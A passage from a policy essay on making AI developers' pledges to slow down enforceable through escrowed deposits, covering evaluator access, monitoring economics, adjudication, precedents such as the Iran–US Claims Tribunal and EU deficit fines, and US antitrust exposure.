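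A pledge should also treat withholding records as a breach, because an examiner can usually prove that records are missing even when nobody can prove what they would have shown.

### What a pledge could limit

Ideally, a pledge would limit something that is easy to define, easy for outsiders to observe, and hard to replace with another source of progress. The obvious candidates all have weaknesses.

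| What the pledge limits | How clearly a contract can define it | Who can observe it | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Clearly, as a number of calculations | Inspectors with data-center records | Better algorithms |
| Share of computing power spent on research | Fairly clearly, once signatories agree on what counts as research | People inside the company | Growth in total computing power |
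| Release dates | Very clearly | Anyone | Internal use of unreleased models |
| Use of new models in AI research | Clearly as a waiting period, poorly as an amount | People inside the company | Older models, more staff or more chips |
| Measured capability | Poorly, because results vary with the tests and the analysis | Anyone for released models, insiders for the rest | Abilities that the tests don't cover |

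Release dates are the easiest to check and probably the least useful, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Unreleased models already affect how fast the field appears to be moving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

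A limit on the share of computing power used for research restricts a company less as it adds chips. If total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a developer that cuts its research share from a half to a quarter will be using as much for research six months later as it did before the cut. The contract would have to limit the amount or keep lowering the share. A cap on training compute also weakens over time, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of calculations.

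A waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days is easier to verify, because an insider can check when a model became available and when researchers began using it. But it may increase the worldwide risk if a foreign rival keeps racing. In one of Gan's simulations, making researchers use older models lowers the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent but raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 87 percent. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the rival can catch up. Devoting a fixed 5 percent of computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety instead lowers the worldwide chance to 41 percent.

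### How fast is too fast?

Signatories care most about capability, but it is difficult to measure even from inside a company. Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much its progress had sped up. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

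If a pledge had capped progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate, the main estimate would show a breach, but the developer's lawyers could cite a defensible analysis that showed none.

Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about a threshold. In the public version of a document released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

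Nobody should lose billions of dollars over the difference between a capability score of 1.97 and one of 2. The score would work better as a trigger for an inspection or a meeting of the signatories. The deposit could then depend on something examiners can count or date, such as the computing power used in a training run or the first day researchers used a new model.

### The evaluators already inside

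In his September plan, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the main terms, which give the team company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff.

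OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower access than METR has at Anthropic.

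| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, plus selected evaluations and documents |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees said | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
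| What the company can ask to remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three can tell readers about redactions or how they affected the conclusions. This right is valuable because redactions can remove most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. That study began before the October announcement, and its terms let Anthropic redact anything that was not public. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That explanation is reasonable, and restraint pledges will keep facing this problem because evidence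 of how fast a developer is moving may also show its rivals how to move faster.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that even Anthropic's arrangement is much of a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which answers one common worry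 about auditors, but the objection about authority seems right. An evaluator that a company can dismiss may still inform the public, but the company's rivals can't safely make their own restraint depend on its reports.

### Could an evaluator certify a breach?

None of these evaluators could certify a breach to an escrow agent today, because there is no pledge for them to check and no agent to report to. Under different terms, they could probably certify breaches of the simpler limits.

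First, evaluators would need a specific claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims, drawing on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. A claim about pace could take the same form. An evaluator with access to the right records could confirm or reject "We waited 14 days before using this model in research," whereas "We are pacing responsibly" is too vague to check.

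Secrecy is less of an obstacle to a certificate than to a public report. An escrow agent needs only the conclusion, and METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely even after the redactions. The accused developer and whoever rules on the evidence would need to see much more, but they could do so in confidence. Under OpenAI's arrangement, Transluce will give its complete findings confidentially to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A restraint pledge would also require giving them to someone outside the company.

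Evaluators' access would also have to stop depending on the developer's goodwill. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The pledge should list what evaluators may see and treat refusing to show it as a breach. Otherwise, a developer could protect its deposit by denying access.

Finally, every signatory would want its rivals to face the same checks it does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single exercise in which METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. The exercise concerned misaligned AI agents, not the pace of development, but it showed that direct competitors will give the same evaluator access. But in September, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should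 report it.

### Why checking gets harder during a pause

A long pause becomes harder to police as it goes on, even with good access. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers two countries that stop developing more capable AI, one of them six months ahead. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. At first, about 81 percent of the follower's progress would come from learning from the leader, but it would have less left to learn as the gap closed.

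Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two, although the visible gap between the countries is the same on each of those dates.

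Less time to respond means that the countries need more intensive monitoring. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and otherwise both race. If p is the chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2p,

so complying is better once p exceeds about 32 percent. With 12 months to respond, the monitors can achieve this even if they would take an average of 31 months to find a breach. With 5.7 months, that average has to fall to 15 months.

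Each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating, which is the most it will pay for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, that buys enough monitoring as long as the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. After month 18.9 of the pause, the follower needs less time than that, and the agreement becomes unsustainable. At half the price, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and at twice the price it can't start at all. If the leader takes two months to restart after discovering a breach, the agreement can last only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

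The agreement lasts longer if cooperation becomes more valuable. If both countries also do the same safety research and can verify it, the pause is safer and the limit moves to month 25.5.

A deposit would also help, although Gan's model does not include one. If a country caught in time also lost a deposit worth 1, complying would be better once the chance of timely discovery exceeded 22 percent. The same spending on monitoring would then be enough until about month 30, ignoring the cost of tying up the money.

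These dates are only illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring rather than estimating them. The direction of the effect is more reliable, if computing power keeps growing during the pause. The problem is worse between close rivals. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could begin at the price of monitoring Gan chose. Leading American developers are only a few months apart, which suggests that a pledge among them would need quick checks from the first day.

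### How close to the danger can a pause begin?

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond if it broke the deal. An AI agreement could use the same idea, known as breakout time. Negotiators would ask how long a skilled and well-equipped team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, rather than whether today's models are dangerous.

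The later a pause begins, the less work a cheating developer has left and the better the AI it can use to do that work. In Gan's model, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, and about 15 of those months go to the first half of the distance. A developer that cheated on a pause at the halfway point could therefore be about three months from such AI, which may be less time than the evaluators need to finish their report.

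Nobody can forecast breakout time precisely, so negotiators might aim for two or three years to be reasonably sure of getting one. They would also need the power to lower the limit if a more efficient training method became public. But a margin that wide might require developers to withdraw models they already sell, and few would sign a contract on those terms. This favors pausing early, while a safe limit would still allow the products that companies depend on.

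### False accusations and missed breaches

Monitors will sometimes accuse an honest developer, although Gan assumes that every reported breach is real. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of breaches and wrongly reports 5 percent of honest signatories each year. If a report costs a signatory its whole deposit, the earlier condition (q − w)D ≥ G, with q at 0.8 and w at 0.05, requires a deposit of at least G/0.75. An honest signatory that posts the minimum would lose an average of 5 percent of its deposit each year, or one fifteenth of what a cheat would gain.

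In the earlier illustration, a month's lead was worth $25 billion. The deposit would then be about $33 billion, and an honest developer would lose an average of about $1.7 billion a year. It would lose nothing in most years, but about once in 20 years it would lose the whole deposit for something it had not done. With four honest signatories, the chance that the monitor accuses at least one is 19 percent in the first year and 64 percent over five years.

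Accusations also become less reliable as the deposit deters more cheating, because there are fewer real breaches to find. If one signatory in ten cheats in a given year, 36 percent of the monitor's accusations are false. If the deposit reduces cheating to one in 50, 75 percent are false. Taking $33 billion on the basis of one accusation would therefore be a mistake.

Changing how much a report costs the developer, or having someone else check it, can greatly reduce the harm. The table shows deposits just large enough to cancel a gain of $25 billion.

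| What happens after a report | Chance that a breach leads to a penalty | Chance that an honest signatory pays in a year | Deposit | Honest signatory's expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It loses the whole deposit | 80% | 5% | $33.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
| A second reviewer, just as accurate and fully independent, must agree | 64% | 0.25% | $39.2 billion | $98 million |
| A second reviewer must agree but repeats half of the false accusations | 64% | 2.5% | $40.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
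| It loses an amount that depends on the size of the breach, and false reports cost a fifth of the deposit | 80% | 5% | $31.6 billion | $316 million |

A second review lets more cheats escape, so the deposit has to be larger, but it can cut an honest signatory's expected loss by more than 90 percent. Most of that benefit disappears if the second reviewer relies on the same faulty records as the first, so the second reviewer should collect some evidence of its own.

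Graduated forfeiture helps only if mistakes tend to look smaller than real breaches. That is plausible for a limit on computing power, because an accounting error might put an honest developer slightly over it, but a month's secret lead would require a much larger excess. Taking a quarter of the deposit after any first report would achieve nothing, because the deposit would have to be four times as large to deter cheating as well as before, and an honest developer's expected loss would be the same.

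Under either reform, even a perfectly honest adjudicator can't punish the one cheat in five that the monitor misses, and that cheat pulls ahead while its rivals keep holding back. The monitor may also catch a cheat too late. If it is equally likely to discover a continuing breach in any month, a detection rate of 80 percent a year means that it finds only a third of breaches within three months. By then the cheat may have a lead worth $78 billion, and a deposit sized for one month's lead would be far too small.

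A second review gives a guilty developer still more time to continue the disputed work. The contract could require an accused developer to suspend that work until the review ends, and entitle it to compensation for the delay if the accusation proves false. The other signatories might share the cost of compensation, which would be small compared with the loss from wrongly taking a whole deposit.

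## Who could hold the money and judge a breach?

Enforcing a pledge backed by a deposit involves four jobs: finding the facts, holding the deposit, ruling on whether the evaluator's report proves a breach, and receiving whatever the developer forfeits. A report that a developer has cheated does not by itself move any money.

A landlord who holds the tenant's deposit, inspects the flat, decides what counts as damage and keeps the deduction is doing all four jobs. Tenants have good reason to distrust that arrangement, and Britain's deposit schemes give some of the jobs to outsiders. A single body in charge of a restraint pledge would be cheaper and quicker than four, and fewer people would see the developers' secrets. But if it kept the forfeits, it would earn money from every guilty verdict. Even if the forfeits went elsewhere, it would be judging its own evidence. In the earlier example,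 a fully independent second review cut an honest developer's expected loss by more than 90 percent, but a judge who had also run the investigation would offer much less protection.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett describe several ways for developers to stop work together when one of them finds a dangerous capability in a model. In a version they consider particularly promising, all the developers hire the same auditor, which tests the models, tells everyone to pause after a failed test and decides when they may resume. They acknowledge that developers might hesitate to give one auditor so much power, especially if it has to make subjective judgments. In their legally backed version, the auditor investigates and makes recommendations, while a regulator decides. With billions of dollars at stake, developers would probably insist on a similar separation between investigating and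 deciding.

### Who should get the forfeited money?

Paying the other signatories seems fair because they held back while the cheat raced. It would also give them a reason to look for breaches, but they might accuse innocent developers too. Suppose two rivals would split the $51 billion deposit from the earlier three-developer illustration, receiving $25.5 billion each. A false accusation with only a 5 percent chance of success would then be worth about $1.3 billion to each of them, enough to justify spending heavily on lawyers.

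Rivals would have some reason to accuse even if they received nothing, because an accused developer may have to suspend the disputed work. If one of three evenly matched developers loses a month, Gan's formula and the same $1.5 trillion prize imply that each of the others gains about $12 billion in expected winnings. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who are behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Letting only the evaluators open a case would be safer. A rival or an employee who suspected a breach could take the evidence to them.

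Evaluators shouldn't receive forfeits either, nor should an organization that pays them. A national treasury is a more neutral recipient, but its government may also control agencies that supply evidence. Destroying the money would remove the financial reason to make false accusations, but then nobody would lose anything if the signatories quietly returned a forfeited deposit to the cheat. The ideal recipient, such as a disaster-relief fund, wants the money, has no part in judging breaches and has no stake in who wins the AI race.

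### The account that Iran stopped topping up

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, in The Hague, ruled on claims between the two sides but did not hold the money. A separate security account guaranteed that Iran would pay the claims it lost. The two governments created the tribunal in 1981 to resolve the crisis over 52 hostages in the American embassy in Tehran and the American freeze on Iranian assets, as McAsey (2016) recounts in *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*.

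The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) quotes the terms of the escrow account. A Dutch bank held the account, and Algeria's central bank acted as escrow agent. The account started with $1 billion of Iran's money, which the United States had released. Whenever payments brought the balance below $500 million, Iran had to top it up promptly. Iran would get the remaining money back only when the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award.

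Iran topped up the account for many years. On November 5, 1992, after large awards, the balance fell to about $254 million. The bank notified Iran the same day, but this time Iran did not restore the minimum. Iran later argued that the private claims still pending came to no more than $62 million before interest, so the account already held enough. The United States replied that the fixed minimum existed so that nobody would have to guess how the claims would turn out.

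The United States filed a complaint with the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in September 1993, and the tribunal took until December 2000 to rule that Iran had been in breach since late 1992. The tribunal expected Iran to comply, so it did not order Iran to pay, but Iran still did not comply. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the tribunal "requested" that Iran restore the balance and acknowledged that it had no power to enforce its decisions.

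To put pressure on Iran, the United States had offered to pay any awards it owed Iran into the account until the balance reached the minimum, and it later asked the tribunal to suspend Iran's remaining claims until Iran paid. The tribunal refused both.

Still, the account served its main purpose. By the 2004 decision, Iran could say that it had paid every award against it and that no private American claims remained unpaid. Claimants could rely on the money already in the account, but not on the promise to add more.

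Iran's refusal to pay is a warning for AI deposits that depend on later payments. If the deposit is a percentage of a developer's market value, a company that doubles in value will have to double its deposit, and it could refuse too. The contract could treat a missed payment as a breach, for which the developer forfeits part of the money already in escrow. It could also keep the interest in the account until the balance reaches the required amount. The tribunal let Iran use the interest on its account this way.

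The delay would be a more serious problem in AI. A party that broke its pledge would still lose its escrowed deposit after a seven-year case, but the race might have ended long before then.

### When governments judge one another

The European Union has tried to use deposits and fines to stop governments from borrowing too much. Its rules limit a government's annual deficit to 3 percent of GDP. If a country breaks the limit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends action. The Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, then decides whether to act.

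According to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*, an offending country would have to deposit 0.2 percent of its GDP under the 1997 rules, plus a tenth of the amount by which its deficit exceeded the limit, up to a total of 0.5 percent of GDP. Countries without excessive deficits would share the interest and any fines, so the governments that judged a breach could profit from finding one.

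The EU Council turned out to be lenient. In November 2003 the European Commission recommended that the Council find that France and Germany had done too little to cut their deficits and give them formal notice to act. Both steps come before sanctions. The Council voted but didn't reach the required majority. It then put both cases on hold, relying on promises from the two governments.

The Commission sued, and the Court of Justice of the European Communities annulled the Council's decision to put the cases on hold (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). The court could do nothing about the failed vote, because a vote that falls short produces no decision to annul. Daniel Gros, who directed a think tank in Brussels, told VOA that the Council still made the final decision on fines. The prospect of sharing the money had not produced a majority, probably in part because any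 government could be the next to need leniency.

The EU tried to fix this in *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011). A deposit or fine of 0.2 percent of GDP would now take effect unless a large majority of the ministers rejected the Commission's recommendation within ten days. Only euro countries other than the accused could vote. Fines would go to a fund for euro countries in financial trouble, not to the countries that had obeyed the rules. But the accused country could ask the Commission to recommend a smaller penalty or none.

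Spain and Portugal asked for leniency in July 2016, within a week of the Council's finding that they had not taken effective action. Spain faced a fine of €2.16 billion and Portugal one of €359 million. The Commission recommended that neither pay anything. The rule meant to make fines almost automatic now made cancelling them almost automatic, because ministers who wanted a fine would have needed a large majority to overturn the recommendation. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* reports that the Council agreed to impose no fines. According to Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal*, Peter Kazimír, who chaired the ministers at the time, acknowledged that they did not want to reverse the Commission's proposals.

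The Council of the European Union canceled Spain's fine in its *Council Implementing Decision on imposing a fine on Spain* (2016), even though it found no exceptional economic circumstances that would justify reducing it. By one measure, Spain had made no overall effort to cut its deficit from 2013 to 2015, when it should have made cuts worth 3 percent of GDP. The Council gave Spain's earlier reforms, a challenging economy and promises to do better as its reasons. It gave similar reasons for canceling Portugal's fine in its *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), and also noted the uncertainty after Britain's vote to leave the EU.

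A developer that broke its pledge could cite years of good safety research, a difficult market and a firm intention to comply from now on. The adjudicator should have no power to consider these excuses. It should answer a narrow question, such as whether researchers used a new model before the waiting period ended, and a schedule in the contract should then set the penalty.

Ministers have been more willing to punish a narrow offense. The 2011 regulation also allows fines for misreporting budget figures, and in 2015 the Council fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. That supports treating false or missing records as breaches in their own right.

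The EU has since reduced the fines for excessive deficits. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), as amended in 2024, requires a euro country that ignores a formal notice to pay up to 0.05 percent of GDP every six months until it takes effective action. For Spain in 2016, each payment would have been at most €541 million. Ministers may find smaller, repeated fines easier to impose, and may soon have to decide whether to impose them.

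In November 2026, the European Commission proposed fining Bulgaria for failing to deal with its excessive deficit, according to Mediapool's *ЕК предлага глоба за България заради несправяне със свръхдефицита* (2026). Ionescu's *Din cauza deficitului bugetar, Bulgaria riscă să bifeze o premieră negativă* (2026) describes this as a possible unwelcome first for the euro area. Budapest Business Journal's *EU Commission Proposes Escalating Hungary’s Excessive Deficit Procedure* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants to step up its case against Hungary.

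Under an AI contract, the adjudicator could likewise take part of the deposit for each month that a breach continued. It would never have to take $51 billion in one decision, but the installments would still have to total more than the developer gained by cheating.

### Which institutions could do each job?

The table gives a rough assessment of the main candidates.

| Candidate | Independence | Technical skill | Speed | Secrecy | Reach across borders |
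|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or trust company | Good, unless it also finances a developer | None needed to hold money | Days | Good | Wide, but subject to government orders |
| Arbitration panel | Good, if named before any dispute | Depends on its members | Weeks to years | Good | Wide, because most countries' courts enforce awards |
| Frontier Model Forum | Poor, because developers are its members | Good | Fast for routine work | Poor between rivals | Founders all American or American-owned |
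| Independent evaluators | Fair | Very good | Weeks or months | Good under the right terms | Unproven in China |
| National agency | Good toward companies, poor toward its own government | Varies | Fast if it can compel answers | Good | Mostly ends at the border |
| New international body | Depends on its member states | Would need to recruit | Years to set up | Members would fear spying | Widest |
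| Software contract | No better than whoever reports the facts | None | Seconds | Poor on a public ledger | Wide |

A bank or trust company is the obvious choice to hold the money. It should keep each deposit in government bonds in a separate account, so that the developer would not lose it if the bank failed. It will want instructions that require no judgment, such as to pay when it receives a certificate from the adjudicator. Banks also protect themselves legally in such arrangements. Under the 1981 agreement on Iran's account, anyone suing the Dutch bank had to sue in Amsterdam, and the bank was not bound by tribunal rulings that harmed its own rights. A bank that lends money for a developer's data centers or sells the developer's shares would have a reason to delay paying out that developer's deposit, so the signatories should choose one with no such business.

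Arbitrators are the most natural judges. Alaga and Schuett suggest that an independent arbitrator, perhaps a panel of experts, could resolve disputes under a pausing agreement. Arbitration is private, and a panel can combine retired judges with people who understand how developers train models. It can be slow, but the signatories could save months by appointing the panel on the day they sign, before anyone knows who will be accused. Several arbitration institutions provide emergency arbitrators, who can, within days or weeks, order a party to stop disputed work while the full case continues.

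The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could handle paperwork and host meetings. Alaga and Schuett suggest a larger role, in which the forum would make pausing a condition of membership and pass warnings between developers but would not test models itself. It would make a poor judge because its members would be judging one another, as European ministers did in 2003. Developers may also not want rivals to investigate them. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which scrutiny of laboratories by other laboratories was among the least popular proposals, though more respondents agreed with it than disagreed.

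Independent evaluators are the best available fact-finders if the contract guarantees their access. A national agency could do the same work with the power to demand records, but it might protect its own country's developers. A new international body would be the most likely to be acceptable to both the United States and China, but creating one would take years, and both countries would worry that its inspectors were spies.

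A smart contract is a program on a shared digital ledger that releases money when it receives a specified message. It can hold a deposit and pay it out in seconds, and a developer that broke its pledge couldn't negotiate its way out of the penalty. But the program can't detect whether a developer trained a model in secret. The developers would still need evaluators to report breaches and an adjudicator to judge them, and a mistaken report would be much harder to correct once the program had paid out.

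Terms enforced by software can also be renegotiated. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in a fund called The DAO and took digital currency worth more than $50 million. Most users of the Ethereum ledger then adopted a new version of it that returned the investors' money. They had a good reason, but the signatories to a restraint pledge might also think they had a good reason to reverse a penalty.

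### Could the signatories give the money back?

A cheat could offer to hold back again in return for its deposit, and its rivals would have good reason to agree. In the four-developer game, if the other three had shared a forfeited deposit of 10, each would give up about 3.3 by returning it and gain 5 from the cheat's restraint. The cheat would lose 5 by holding back and its rivals would gain 15 in total, so any refund between 5 and 15 would leave everyone better off.

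Such a deal would be harder if the contract named an outsider as a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone who can enforce a contract without having signed it. If a disaster-relief fund had a legal right to forfeited deposits, the signatories could not return them without its consent. In English law, for example, the parties generally cannot cancel a beneficiary's right after the beneficiary has told the party that owes the benefit that it accepts, unless the contract allows it. The fund would have little reason to agree, because the cheat's renewed restraint would be worth far less to it than $51 billion. An AI safety charity would be a worse choice, because it might well return the money to stop a dangerous training run.

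The cheat could still try to settle with the fund before the ruling, when the fund doesn't know whether it will receive anything. A certain $30 billion is better than an even chance of $51 billion. The contract should therefore prevent the fund from settling or withdrawing a case.

Some signatories that breach the pledge may seem too important to punish. A government might not want its leading developer to lose billions while foreign rivals were catching up, and some signatories have a stake in others. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, so it would lose money if Anthropic forfeited its deposit. When European ministers had to decide whether to punish a fellow member, they found reasons not to. Under an automatic rule, the bank pays within a few days after the adjudicator certifies a breach, and no signatory votes on whether to punish. The pressure would then fall on the arbitrators,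 who would find it easier to resist if they had fixed terms and the signatories had paid them in advance.

All the signatories might also want to end the agreement early, either for a sound reason, such as an outsider overtaking them, or because they regret signing. The contract could list the events that would end the duty to hold back, and otherwise allow the signatories to end it by unanimous vote after, say, 90 days' notice. The deposits should stay in escrow until the evaluators had checked the whole period, including the notice period, so that the signatories could not use the vote to excuse earlier breaches.

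The contract must also settle what happens to a deposit if nobody acts. Iran's money had to stay in the security account until the tribunal's president issued a certificate, and in 2004, 23 years after the account opened, Iran was still waiting. A developer would be unlikely to risk $51 billion on such terms. But if the bank returned every deposit on a fixed date unless the adjudicator had already found a breach, a guilty developer could recover its deposit by delaying the case. One compromise is to return deposits on a fixed date unless the evaluators have opened a case by then. The adjudicator would have 60 days to rule on an open case, plus a day for each day the accused developer withheld records.

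A fixed term also limits the damage from a badly written contract, because signatories that dislike its conditions can wait for it to expire instead of renegotiating. But every new term gives each developer another chance to refuse.

### What if a government takes the deposit?

Iran's security account began with money the United States had frozen. Some of the assets the United States transferred in 1981 were at overseas branches of American banks, so a Chinese developer would gain little protection by depositing its money at an American bank's London branch. An American developer would have similar doubts about a bank in China.

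Freezing a developer's deposit would punish the developer and also remove its financial reason not to race, since it couldn't recover the money whatever it did. The contract could release a developer from its duties if a government froze its deposit and did not restore access within, say, a month. That would give rival governments a reason not to freeze the deposit. But a government that wanted its own developer to race could use the same clause to release it, so the clause should exclude freezes by a developer's own government.

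The American government can block payments in dollars and freeze Treasury bonds, so both are poor collateral for a Chinese developer. Money held in a third country is safer, but that country's government could still freeze it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU and Switzerland, which is usually neutral, froze Russian central bank reserves held in their territory. Dividing each deposit between two countries would at least prevent a single government from freezing all of it.

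If a state owns or controls a developer, the contract should also waive any immunity the developer could claim. The parties to the 1981 agreement on Iran's account waived immunity for disputes under the agreement, including suits in the Dutch courts.

### Two ways to divide the jobs

The following arrangements seem plausible, assuming that the law allows them.

| Job | American developers only | With Chinese developers |
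|---|---|---|
| Holding the deposits | A trust company with no other business with the signatories, holding Treasury bonds | Central banks of two neutral countries, holding gold and currencies other than the dollar and the yuan |
| Finding the facts | Evaluators inside each company, with a different organization reviewing any accusation | Joint American, Chinese and neutral teams, mainly checking computing power |
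| Ruling on a breach | Five arbitrators, named at signing | Nine judges, of whom each government appoints three and the rest are neutral |
| Receiving forfeits | A disaster-relief fund, as third-party beneficiary | An international health or disaster fund |

The American version is weakest at finding the facts. Even an honest bank and honest arbitrators could act on a wrong report or never receive one. Only a few organizations have the skill to evaluate frontier developers, so the second reviewer may have trained with the original evaluators and may not be fully independent of them.

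In the version with China, a panel of nine judges would not necessarily deadlock. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal had the same structure and ruled against Iran, even though Iran had appointed three of its members. Checking computing power would miss some progress from better algorithms, but it would expose fewer secrets than giving foreign inspectors the access that METR has at Anthropic.

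The weakest point is that either government could promise to repay its developer for a forfeited deposit. The money would stay in escrow and the evaluators would find nothing wrong, but the developer would no longer fear losing it. The United States or China could afford to repay even $51 billion if the alternative were falling behind in AI. But nobody would reimburse a government, so a pledge that included Chinese developers would probably need deposits from both governments as well as from the companies.

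## Would such an agreement be legal?

In the United States, a private contract among frontier developers to limit their AI work would probably break antitrust law. A court might then stop the escrow agent from paying out a forfeited deposit, which would make the deposit useless.

### Slowing down together

American law treats a company that slows down by itself very differently from rivals that agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning that they won't consider why the companies made them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that an agreement among competitors to limit output is a classic example. A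 coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

Even if federal enforcers did not challenge a pause, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could bring antitrust cases (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

The first such case came six days after Amodei's September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for an exemption.

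*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as evidence that they meant to go ahead anyway.

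The companies have a reasonable defense. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. Executives who praise the same essay have not agreed on how much to slow down, or when. The plaintiffs' strongest evidence may be the OpenAI policy chief's statement that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If the developers signed a restraint pledge, they could no longer deny having an agreement.

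### The evidence a pledge would create

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as commitment, verification and consequences for cheating, also help to prove that an unlawful agreement existed and what its terms were. A deposit would show that the developers expected to be tempted to compete and had put up money to stop themselves.

The threshold may be the most damaging evidence, because it shows that each developer signed on condition that its rivals did. In the 1990s Toys "R" Us pressed toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. The makers didn't want to lose those sales to one another, but they agreed after the retailer assured them that their rivals would do the same. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had illegally agreed with one another, although each had dealt with the retailer rather than directly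 with the others.

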